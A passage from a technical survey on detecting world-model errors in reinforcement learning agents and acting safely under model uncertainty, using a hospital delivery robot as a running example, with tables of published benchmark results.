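Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, a paper presented at the ICML conference in 2025, tried to avoid choosing a threshold. They studied lasting changes to an environment, which they call novelties, and used DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3. Their measure of surprise is the divergence that also appears in DreamerV3's loss, between the encoder's codes and the codes predicted from memory. They compare it with two other divergences:

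KL[q(z | h, o) ‖ p(z | h)] ≤ KL[q(z | h, o) ‖ p(z | h₀)] − KL[q(z | h, o) ‖ q(z | h₀, o)]

The symbol h₀ stands for an empty memory. The left-hand side is the surprise. The first term on the right measures how wrong a prediction without any memory would have been, and the last term measures how much the encoder's codes change when it is given only the image. In a familiar environment, memory makes predictions much better, so the inequality holds. The detector raises an alarm when the inequality fails.

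Suppose that on a dry floor the three values are 1, 12 and 3. The surprise of 1 is below 12 − 3 = 9, so there is no alarm. When the hospital robot slides, the values might be 8, 10 and 6. The surprise of 8 is now above 10 − 6 = 4, so there is an alarm.

The researchers introduced changes into Atari games, grid worlds and simulated robots, and ran 300 episodes in each changed environment. Of the two competing methods, PP-Mare compares the image decoded from the predicted latent state with the one decoded from the updated latent state, and RIQN accumulates the errors of an ensemble of five models over time. Both need tuned settings. The table gives the average delay in steps and the AUROC for five of the changes.

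| Change | KL bound | PP-Mare | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars become invisible | under 0.01 / at least 0.99 | 2.3 / at least 0.99 | 2.9 / 0.94 |
| Kangaroo: floors swapped | 9.9 / 0.79 | 85.2 / 0.28 | 166.3 / 0.54 |
| Boxing: one arm | 52.6 / 0.71 | 22.5 / 0.61 | 347.5 / 0.51 |
| Pole on a cart: low perturbation | 51.9 / 0.80 | 45.4 / 0.53 | 6.2 / 0.92 |
| Four-legged robot: low damping | 89.8 / 0.51 | 49.1 / 0.45 | 94.3 / 0.43 |

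In unchanged environments, the KL bound's false-positive rate was at most 1%, while RIQN's averaged 31% in the Atari games and 28% on the simulated robots. RIQN's short detection delay on the cart is less impressive than it looks, because its false-positive rate there was as high as 68%, and a detector that raises alarms most of the time will soon raise one after any change.

The KL bound clearly detects changes that alter the picture or break the rules of a game. It did no better than guessing when the damping changed on the four-legged robot, where the other two methods also failed. On the cart, it detected changes in damping moderately well, with an AUROC of about 0.78. The bound also has no threshold, so an engineer who finds it too sensitive or too slow has no setting to adjust.

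### Faulty sensors

A large prediction error may mean that the environment has changed or that a sensor has failed. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2026) assume in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* that a sensor has failed. When surprise is abnormally high in an agent with several sensors, their method searches for the subset of sensors that gives the least surprise and ignores the rest. During training, the method drops sensors at random so that the model can work without some of them.

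Experiments tested the new method with DreamerV3 in the driving simulator CARLA and in Safety Gymnasium, a set of navigation tasks with hazards. The sensors were corrupted with noise, glare, jitter, blockages and delays. The baselines were an ordinary agent, one trained on images with Gaussian noise, and one trained with missing sensors but without a way to decide which to ignore. With up to five failed sensors in CARLA, the ordinary agent's score often fell to around zero or below, while the new method usually scored highest. The agent trained on Gaussian noise did about as well as the new method on that kind of noise.

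An agent with only one sensor can't switch to another. If an image's reconstruction error is still more than five standard deviations above normal after an attempt to remove the noise, the method instead rejects the image and continues from the model's own prediction. When the researchers corrupted 75% of the input to NVIDIA's Cosmos model, the same idea raised a quality score for its videos from 0.755 to 0.810.

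The supplement to *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* describes a car that meets something unfamiliar, such as an accident on the road. The car failed every time when it made no special response, and in 63% of cases when it was instructed to respond, for example by pulling over. When it also kept the surprising images out of its latent state, it failed in 8% of cases. This is encouraging, but the instruction to respond came from outside the detector.

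In the main tests, at least one sensor always worked, and the rule favours whichever sensors agree best with the prediction. Suppose the hospital robot predicts an empty corridor, and its laser scanner shows one, but its camera shows water. The robot would ignore the camera, the only sensor that had detected the danger, because it disagrees with the prediction.

### Setting the threshold from past runs

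Conformal calibration gives a threshold a known false-alarm rate. Suppose engineers record 99 normal crossings that they kept out of training and note the largest prediction error in each. They set the threshold at the 95th smallest of these errors. If the next crossing is also normal, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold.

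The calculation doesn't depend on how good the model is or how its errors are distributed. But it requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the old and new crossings would be equally probable in any order. Successive moments within a crossing aren't exchangeable, because one large error tends to follow another. Whole crossings may be exchangeable, but not if the hospital changes its floor wax between the old crossings and the new ones.

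In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) applied this to a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre while a technician steers it from more than 7,000 miles away. They trained a world model on 83 normal runs. For each of the other runs, they smoothed the score over 50 steps, giving the latest steps the most weight, and took the highest value. They used 7 normal runs to set the threshold and tested on 7 other normal runs and 9 failures, mostly dropped cables. They averaged the results over 32 random divisions of the normal runs.

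| Score | Normal runs accepted | Failures detected | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model's own uncertainty | 87.9% | 95.1% | 92.0% |
| World model's prediction error | 88.3% | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| Improbability of the latent state (logpZO) | 86.8% | 91.3% | 89.3% |
| Distance to the nearest normal example | 80.7% | 55.2% | 66.4% |
| Image reconstruction error | 80.6% | 45.8% | 61.0% |
| Smoothness of movement (SPARC) | 64.7% | 25.3% | 42.6% |
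| Random scores | 55.3% | 25.7% | 38.7% |

Here the model's uncertainty did better than comparing its predictions with reality. Ward and colleagues suggest that a prediction can turn out right by chance in an unfamiliar situation, while high uncertainty is harder to produce by chance. In one failure, the uncertainty also rose before the robot dropped the cable. These results are the opposite of those from the slippery car, so an agent has good reason to monitor both signals. But with nine failures, one run changes a score by 11 percentage points, and the top three scores are too close to rank.

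Seven calibration runs are also very few. Setting the alarm threshold at the highest of seven values gives an average false-alarm rate of 1/8, or 12.5%, across possible sets of seven runs. There is an 8% chance (0.7⁷) that a particular set gives a rate above 30%. Lowering the average to 5% would take at least 19 runs.

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs fail, and the detector has the accuracy in the table's first row. It catches nine or ten failures and also raises an alarm in about 120 normal runs, so only 7% of its alarms are real.

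### A threshold that adapts

When conditions change, a fixed threshold loses its guarantee. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the threshold after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

The target α is the share of steps on which the error is allowed to exceed the threshold, αₜ is the rate used at step t, and γ is now a step size. The term errₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise. The next threshold is the value below which a share 1 − αₜ₊₁ of past errors fell.

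Cao and Bansal use a target miss rate of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05. If the working rate is 0.20, a miss lowers it to 0.20 + 0.05 × (0.2 − 1) = 0.16, and the threshold rises from the 80th percentile of past errors to the 84th. A hit raises it to 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.21, and the threshold falls to the 79th percentile. A miss moves the rate four times as far as a hit, in the opposite direction, which keeps the long-run miss rate near one in five.

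Gibbs and Candès prove that after T steps, the actual miss rate differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

With these settings, the miss rate after T steps must be within 17/T of 20%. After 100 steps it could be from 3% to 37%, but after 1,000 steps it must be within 1.7 percentage points of 20%. This holds for any sequence of data, exchangeable or not. In a test on stock prices, a fixed threshold failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one stayed close to its target.

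The guarantee covers only the average over time, so all the misses could occur on wet floors. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one. The method can also meet its target with a useless model, since after five misses in a row the working rate falls from 0.20 to 0 and the threshold becomes infinite, which no error can exceed. Cao and Bansal therefore cap the threshold, but their guarantee then requires exchangeable runs again. In their tests on a real robot arm, it guarantees with a probability of at least 75% that the fraction of steps in which the error exceeds the threshold is at most 0.45 + 17/T.

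An adaptive threshold is also a poor alarm by itself. If the whole corridor stays wet, the threshold rises until the prediction error exceeds it on only one step in five, the same rate as on a dry floor. That rate then no longer shows that anything has changed, but the height of the threshold still does. Cao and Bansal use the height to measure how far off the model may be.

### Forty-five alarms a minute

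Suppose prediction errors exceed a fixed threshold on only 5% of normal steps. Cao and Bansal's real robot arm takes 15 steps a second, so it would raise 0.05 × 15 × 60 = 45 false alarms a minute, too many for the arm to be usable if it stopped at each one.

The usual solution is to pool evidence over time. If the robot raises an alarm only when at least 5 of the 15 steps in a second exceed the threshold, and the steps are independent, it will raise a false alarm about once every 27 minutes, or once every five hours if it requires at least 6. Real errors come in clusters, because a single bump can disturb several steps, so the actual false alarm rates would be higher. Ward and colleagues avoid the problem by calibrating on the highest smoothed score in each run.

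Pooling errors over several steps delays the alarm. Even if the error exceeds the threshold at every step on the wet floor, five steps take a third of a second, and a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels half a metre in that time. At the same step rate, a 50-step window like Ward and colleagues' spans more than three seconds, although it gives recent steps the most weight.

A *cumulative sum*, the method RIQN uses, reacts faster to large errors than to small ones. It keeps a running total

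Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + eₜ − d)

and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit. The allowance d is slightly larger than a normal error. If d is 2 centimetres and the limit is 10, an error of 13 centimetres triggers the alarm at once, repeated errors of 4 centimetres trigger it after six steps, and errors below 2 centimetres never do. But someone has to choose both numbers, which requires some idea of how large the errors will be after a change that nobody has seen yet.

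### What the comparison cannot catch

The agent can compare a prediction with reality only after it has acted, which is why Cao and Bansal call their method reactive. If the robot's first slide ends in a collision with the nurse, even an accurate alarm comes too late. The check is most useful when small errors come before large ones, for example when the wheels slip slightly at the edge of a puddle.

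*Variables the agent doesn't observe* produce no prediction error. If the robot has no microphone, all its predictions may come true even while its motor wakes patients across the ward. Even a wet floor can go unnoticed while the robot rolls straight ahead at a constant speed, because the water affects its motion only when it brakes or turns. Comparing latent states can hide more errors. If the encoder discards information about the water, neither the predicted nor the inferred state includes it, and the two can match perfectly. In Dreamer models, the encoder also receives the model's memory, so the inferred state isn't fully independent of the prediction.

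A surprising outcome can occur by chance even when the environment hasn't changed. Suppose the model correctly predicts a one-in-three chance of a slide, and engineers measure surprise as −ln of the probability the model gave to the outcome. A slide has a surprise of 1.10 and a safe crossing 0.41, so the average is 0.64. If a new floor wax raises the true chance of a slide to one half, the average rises only to 0.75. Individual crossings vary by about 0.33 around the average, so engineers need roughly 30 crossings before the change exceeds two standard errors.

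The comparison also tests only the actions the agent takes, so it can't find a model's errors about a lift the robot never tries. When an agent reaches a neglected part of its environment, the detector may report a change where there is none. In one of Zollicoffer and colleagues' grid worlds, the researchers disabled the goal, but the detector often flagged the back of a door instead. The door hadn't changed, but the trained agent had never had a reason to look back at it. Accuracy was 49%, and rose to 91% when the researchers also trained the agent from the other side of the map.

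Finally, the size of a prediction error is a poor measure of danger. Domberg and Schildbach point out that a car can correct an error along its lane more easily than one sideways, so a sideways error can be more dangerous than one of the same size along the lane. Ward and colleagues warn that a harmless change in background colour could set off their detector.

### When detection is possible at all

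Some of these limits would remain even with a better detector. In the standard theory, a learner is trained only on normal examples and must find a rule that separates them from abnormal ones it has never seen. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is impossible in several settings, though some practical cases do not meet the conditions of those proofs.

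If the same observation can be either normal or abnormal, no rule can always classify it correctly. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that a detector may still be unable to learn an error-free rule even if normal and abnormal observations never overlap. Suppose the robot measures grip and has recorded values of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.55 on normal floors. A floor with a grip of 0.51 could be normal, or it could fall in a narrow range of dangerous values between the normal ones. More measurements shrink the gaps between known normal values but never close them all.

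A guaranteed distance between the two kinds solves the problem. If every dangerous floor differs from every normal one by more than 0.1, the robot can flag any floor that is more than 0.1 from all its recorded values. It then never misses a dangerous floor, and its false alarms become rarer as it collects more data. Garov and Chaudhuri compare several assumptions:

| Assumption | Can detection be learned? | Is there a limit, known in advance, on the data needed? |
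|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Not in general | No |
| A minimum distance between normal and abnormal | Yes | Yes, if the normal range has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the probability density of either kind varies smoothly | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| No overlap, and the normal region is convex (without dents or holes) | Not with two or more measurements | No |
| No overlap, a convex normal region and a continuous normal distribution | Yes | No |

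A detector monitoring a world model can only distinguish two situations if they differ in the input it receives. If a robot's encoder gives mopped and polished floors the same latent state, a detector that uses only that state can't tell them apart, however much normal data it is trained on. The robot can still distinguish the floors by braking briefly and comparing how far it rolls with how far its model predicted, if the model makes that prediction.

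## Acting safely when the model may be wrong

Suppose the hospital robot has braked on the shiny floor and rolled further than its model predicted. It still has medicine to deliver. It can plan more cautiously, let a separate component overrule its plans, stop and call someone, or gather data to correct the model. Each option takes time or makes the robot less useful, and engineers have to prepare most of them before the robot reaches a wet floor.

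### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

*Pessimism* lowers the predicted value of actions whose results the model is unsure about. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, applied it to policies that learn from a fixed set of recordings. They replace the model's reward with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a)

where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the price of uncertainty. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, every policy earns at least as much on average in the real environment as in the penalized model. A policy then has nothing to gain from exploiting the model's mistakes.

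The λ in the proof is very large. With a maximum reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, λ is 99, so a model error of 0.01 lowers the reward for that step by 0.99, almost the maximum. In practice, engineers tune λ, and Yu and colleagues take u from the variance the model predicts. The guarantee no longer holds if that variance is too small.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead divides the actions available in each state into known and unknown. An action counts as known only if the method can guarantee that the model's error there is below a limit. Any rollout that takes an unknown action ends in an extra state called HALT, which carries a large negative reward. Yu and colleagues point out that their softer penalty has the advantage of letting a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. A robot trained with HALT would not cross even two metres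 of unfamiliar floor to reach a familiar corridor.

Newer methods build on both ideas. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a graded penalty in known regions and stops rollouts when they enter unknown ones. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a range of policies with different degrees of caution instead of using a fixed penalty, which needs careful tuning and can restrict later exploration. A hospital could then start with a cautious policy and change later.

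### Planning for the worst model in a set

A *robust decision process* replaces the single model with a set 𝒫 of possible dynamics. The agent looks for the policy with the best result under the worst member of the set:

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ]

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) relates this to a game in which the agent picks a policy and an opponent picks the dynamics.

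The size of the set determines how cautious the agent is. In the earlier example, a safe crossing earns 10 points, a fall loses 200 and the detour earns 5. The model predicts fall rates of 0.2% on a matte floor, 1% on a shiny one and 2% on one with a visible puddle. The robot assumes each true rate could be up to a certain number of percentage points higher than predicted, and this number is the radius of the set. The table gives the worst-case value of crossing.

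| Radius | Matte floor | Shiny floor | Puddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9.6 | 7.9 | 5.8 |
| 1 point | 7.5 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| 2 points | 5.4 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| 3 points | 3.3 | 1.6 | −0.5 |

With a radius of 0, the robot crosses all three floors. With a radius of 2, it crosses only the matte one, which is the right decision if the shiny floor's true fall rate is 3%. With a radius of 3, it always takes the detour, so the model no longer affects its choice. If the predictions were right, the robot loses 4.6 points each time it avoids a matte floor.

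Most practical methods assume *rectangularity*, which lets the opponent choose the worst dynamics separately in each state, or for each action in each state. Grand-Clément explains that this makes good policies efficient to compute. But it can also make the agent too cautious. Suppose a route crosses five floors, each with a fall rate between 1% and 3%. The worst-case chance of a fall is 14.1% if all five floors can have the 3% rate at once, but 6.8% if only one can and the others stay at 1%.

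*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) adds this kind of caution to a trained agent without retraining it. The planner predicts the next state, shifts the prediction within a small radius in the direction that lowers its value most, and continues the rollout from there. In tests on a simulated arm and a hopping robot, the planner lost less performance than the original policy when properties such as mass and friction changed. On the hopping robot, radii from 0.045 to 0.075 worked well, but performance declined at 0.12.

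Their method's pessimism can also shift states outside the training data, where the model is unreliable, so the researchers cut off rollouts where the ensemble disagreed strongly. Without this cutoff, the arm did worse than with the original policy. The researchers acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee over several steps, because it uses a value function learned under normal conditions.

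No formula can set the radius until someone decides how much safety is worth. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) finds that, for a fixed amount of data, a tighter error bound holds with less confidence. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) suggests plotting performance against robustness as the set grows, then choosing a point on the curve. Whoever has to accept the loss in performance can then see how large it is at each level of robustness.

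### When caution does more harm than good

A pessimistic agent avoids actions for which it has little data, even if they are good. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a built-in effect of pessimism. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with two slot-machine arms. The data cover only the first arm, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, an agent always pulls the first arm, even if the second always pays out.

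Their alternative, NEUBAY, trains a policy to do well on average across 100 learned models. The policy has a memory, so it can try the unknown arm briefly and adapt. The researchers also added penalties of different sizes. The table gives average scores.

| Benchmark | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots, D4RL | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Walking robots, NeoRL | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
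| Object manipulation | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Mazes | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Large penalties clearly hurt, but the comparison is biased towards the version without a penalty, because the researchers had tuned the other settings for it. Some tasks also improved a lot with a penalty, such as one hopping-robot dataset where the score rose from 54.2 to 105.8. The best cautious method in their comparison scored 83.6 on the first benchmark, ahead of NEUBAY's 80.1. NEUBAY is also somewhat cautious, since it ends rollouts when ensemble disagreement exceeds the highest value in the recordings.

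These scores measure average performance in simulations, where a fall only lowers the score. Trying the unknown arm does little harm, but an unknown floor could injure someone. For a hospital, the benchmark results are a reason to keep penalties moderate, but not to remove them.

### Overruling unsafe actions

Pessimism changes how an agent chooses its plans. A *safety filter* leaves the agent as it is and replaces individual actions that it predicts will lead to harm. It needs a measure of how close the system is to failure, called the margin l(z), which is negative once a failure has occurred. The *safety value* is the smallest margin the system will have from now on if it does everything it can to avoid failure:

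V(zₜ) = min{ l(zₜ), max over a of V(zₜ₊₁) }

Suppose a trolley stands one metre ahead of the robot, the robot can't steer around it, and the margin is the distance to the trolley. On a dry floor the robot can stop in 0.4 metres, so V is 0.6. On a wet floor it needs 1.4 metres, so V is −0.4 and a collision is inevitable, although the trolley is still a metre away. A fast delivery could make up for the collision in a sum of rewards, but not in the safety value, which depends only on the worst moment.

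Before each action, the filter predicts the next latent state. If that state's safety value V is above a threshold δ, the filter lets the planned action through. Otherwise, a *fallback policy*, trained only to keep V high, takes over.

In recent systems, a classifier learns the margin from recordings labelled as safe or failed. The safety value and the fallback policy then learn from rollouts in the world model, so they inherit its errors. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy) describes a simulated car that must avoid a rectangular danger zone. No training recording showed a car entering the zone. In the model's rollout, the car reached the zone and then jumped to a safe place, so a filter trained on such rollouts could learn that the zone is harmless.

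### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, counts unfamiliar predictions as failures. It adds the model's epistemic uncertainty u to the latent state and changes the margin to

min{ l(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive scaling factor. The margin becomes negative if either a known failure occurs or u exceeds the threshold ε. Because the safety value looks ahead, the filter also avoids familiar states from which the robot would be forced into unfamiliar ones.

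The method trains an ensemble to predict the next latent state. It calculates u as the spread of the members' combined prediction minus the average spread of their individual predictions. It sets the threshold by conformal calibration on whole runs.

A simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The researchers tested each filter from 1,000 random starting positions. LatentSafe is an earlier filter without the uncertainty term.

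| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Share filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Trained only on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 13.5% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| UNISafe with simple ensemble disagreement | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate compared with no filter, but it intervened far more often than LatentSafe. Simple ensemble disagreement produced slightly fewer failures than UNISafe but left 28% of the tasks unfinished. The third row shows the value of recorded failures. The filter given only successes, which treated everything else as unfamiliar, lowered the failure rate by 2 percentage points compared with LatentSafe, while UNISafe lowered it by 10.

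The researchers replayed 50 recorded failures on a real robot arm playing the block-stacking game Jenga, and UNISafe again prevented more of them than LatentSafe. They acknowledge that their statistical guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar transitions, not the safety of the whole system. The method assumes the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and meets no unknown disturbances. A familiar prediction can also be wrong, and in that case nothing prompts UNISafe to intervene.

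### Adding caution when predictions fail

Cao and Bansal designed their filter for such cases. The adaptive conformal update described earlier turns the model's recent errors in predicting the latent state into a radius q. The filter then assumes that the next latent state could be anywhere within that radius of the prediction ẑ, and uses the lowest safety value it finds there:

V̄ = min of V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ min(q, q_max)

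Suppose the predicted state has a safety value of 0.30, which falls by 0.1 per unit of distance, and the fallback takes over at 0.15. With a radius of 0.5, V̄ is 0.25 and the planned action goes ahead. If larger errors raise the radius to 2, V̄ drops to 0.10 and the fallback takes over. The cap q_max keeps the search from reaching latent states that don't correspond to real ones. The filter starts with the full radius q_max because it hasn't yet observed any errors.

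The first test used the car in the slippery zone, where UNISafe's disagreement score gave no warning. A filter called ACoFi compares the safety value with its training target. Its signal also stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because both quantities came from the same wrong model and so agreed with each other. With Cao and Bansal's filter, the rising prediction error widened the radius, and the fallback steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

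In the second test, a simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model had learned from 3,000 recordings, 1,286 of which showed failures. When the model had only its natural errors, the new filter failed least often and succeeded about as often as the others. The researchers then made the model less accurate, either by changing the length of its time steps or by giving it images up to four steps old.

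Under these shifts, the new filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe and ACoFi. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it kept classifying states as unfamiliar, so the arm often stalled. Cao and Bansal suspect that ensembles disagree more often on a complicated task with many contacts. Their own filter also left more tasks unfinished, because the arm's ordinary policy had never learned to resume after an intervention. They consider an unfinished task less serious than a failure because the arm can try again, but if a ward urgently needs medicine, an unfinished delivery could be a failure too.

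The hardware test consisted of 480 runs in which a real arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recordings under each of three conditions. They counted how many failures a filter prevented and how many successes it preserved. Both counts are necessary because a filter that always stopped the arm would prevent every failure but preserve no successes.

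- Under normal conditions, all the filters prevented many failures.
- When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new filter prevented many.
- When the model received images ten steps old, or two-thirds of a second at 15 steps per second, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the new one.

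The replays repeat recorded actions, so UNISafe could not stall here as it did in the simulation. The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 to 18 for the others. That was fast enough, since each step lasts 67 milliseconds.

Besides being reactive, the filter has no formal safety guarantee and needs more computation. The guarantee for the radius requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs, and Cao and Bansal also warn that they may not if the calibration runs contain no recovery manoeuvres. Another weakness follows from the design, because the filter considers states other than the predicted one but evaluates each with a safety value learned from the old dynamics. The fallback policy comes from the same model. Steering away still worked at 1.5 times the expected speed, but braking might not work on ice.

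### Stopping or asking for help

Every fallback needs a safe state it can reach. A delivery robot can stand still in an empty corridor, but a quadcopter can't switch off its motors in flight. Stopping can also be less safe than moving on, for example in front of a fire exit. The Cruise car in San Francisco had a fallback, but it pulled over when it should have stayed where it was.

The fallback also has to start early enough. Suppose the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, needs 1.4 metres to stop on a wet floor, and takes a third of a second to confirm an alarm. It travels 0.5 metres while confirming the alarm, so it has to detect the problem at least 1.9 metres before it reaches the nurse. Software agents also need a working way to stop, which the model in Anthropic's January incident lacked.

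Asking a person is useful only if the answer can change the decision. Suppose the robot gives even odds that the floor is dry, with a 1% fall rate, or wet, with a 10% rate. Crossing is worth 7.9 points on the dry floor and −11 on the wet one, so without more information the robot takes the detour for 5. A nurse who always knows the answer raises the average to

0.5 × 7.9 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.45

so the robot should ask if the interruption costs less than 1.45 points. If she is wrong 10% of the time, asking is worth only about 0.5 points. If she is wrong more than about 15% of the time, it is worth nothing, because the robot should take the detour even when she says the floor is dry.

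A robot that asks a person for help should ask about something the person knows. A nurse can say whether someone has just mopped, but she probably can't judge the robot's stopping distance, so "Is the floor wet?" is a better question than "Can I cross?" The robot also needs to alert her early enough for her to answer. In Tempe, the Uber operator's alert came too late. If most alarms are false, people may stop paying attention to them.

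A robot that is confidently wrong won't ask staff a question, so they need a way to stop it without waiting for one. The robot has to obey even when its model predicts no problem with continuing.

### Repairing the model

Stopping avoids one accident but doesn't improve the model. Hansen and Wang improved their model by collecting recordings where it seemed least reliable, and Seo and colleagues suggest using UNISafe's uncertainty in the same way. This conflicts with using uncertainty as a safety filter, because the filter steers the robot away from the unfamiliar states where it would need to collect data. If the filter always overrides data collection, the robot never learns how wet floors behave and must keep avoiding them.

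Collecting the missing data can be dangerous and slow. The detour becomes better once the robot's fall rate on a floor reaches 2.4%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower than that, the robot needs about 124 crossings without a fall. Even if the true rate is only 1%, it has a 29% chance of completing that many without falling. Engineers can reduce the harm by testing at night, without patients nearby, and by starting slowly. But recordings of slow crossings in an empty corridor don't show how the robot behaves at full speed or how nurses react to it. If the model can't represent water, the engineers also have to add that ability before the new data can help.

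The filter can distort the new data. Suppose the policy repeatedly steers the robot toward a nurse, and the fallback stops it each time. If the log contains the policy's proposed action instead of the fallback's, the retrained model will learn that driving toward nurses ends safely. Engineers can prevent this by recording both actions and training the model on the one the robot performed.

Wang and colleagues treat feedback and updates as a separate stage of a world model's life because errors can persist through them. They also list attacks that target this stage, so an attacker could use an update to make the model worse. Retraining the encoder can change what the latent states mean, so engineers must also retrain the safety value and recalibrate the thresholds. The old model with a lower speed limit may be safer until they have tested the new version on both old and new floors.

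### Proofs about a modelled world

All the methods so far leave an unknown chance of harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes giving AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee with three components. A *world model* describes how the system affects its environment, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model. ARIA, a British research funding agency, launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to develop this approach.

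For the hospital robot, the specification might be that it never hits a person. The world model might assume that the robot detects people at least 0.5 metres away, that they then stand still, that the brakes respond within 0.1 seconds, and that the floor's friction coefficient μ is at least 0.2. At speed v, the robot stops within

0.1v + v²/(2μg)

metres, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. The verifier can then prove that the robot is safe at speeds up to 1.2 metres per second. On a soapy floor with μ = 0.05, however, it would need about 1.6 metres to stop from that speed. The proof contains no mistake, but one of its assumptions is false.

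This is the main objection to the approach, and it predates the proposal. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) cites the argument that nobody can reliably link an agent's actions to real outcomes without a complete physical model of the world. It also quotes researchers who doubt that engineers can always identify which features of the environment they need to model.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* anticipates part of the objection, arguing that the world model doesn't have to be complete because the necessary detail depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. The model should cover every effect that matters for the specification and, where feasible, overestimate what could go wrong. If the robot's model allows for μ as low as 0.05, for example, the proof covers the soapy floor, but the highest safe speed falls to 0.65 metres per second.

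The reply is convincing for narrow tasks, where engineers can list the relevant effects and measure them. It is weaker for systems that act in many different environments, because someone has to know in advance which effects matter. Overestimating every danger can also leave no useful behavior to certify. If a nurse may step out directly in front of the robot, the only speed that guarantees no collision is zero. The proposal allows a probability distribution over several world models, so a guarantee could instead limit the chance of a collision. That limit would depend on the probabilities being right.

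*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no finite formal verifier can certify every case of acceptable behaviour if the cases can be arbitrarily complex, however much computing power is available. This objection is less serious for the hospital robot. If the robot takes only actions that the verifier has approved, it will skip any safe action that the verifier can't approve, which makes it somewhat less useful but causes no harm.

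False assumptions remain the larger problem. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that a system has to keep checking whether the conditions behind its safety case still hold. Current world models often leave those conditions out. The hospital robot could estimate the floor's friction whenever it brakes and drop to the lower speed limit if the estimate falls below 0.2. But this would help only if the robot braked on the soapy patch before it met the nurse.
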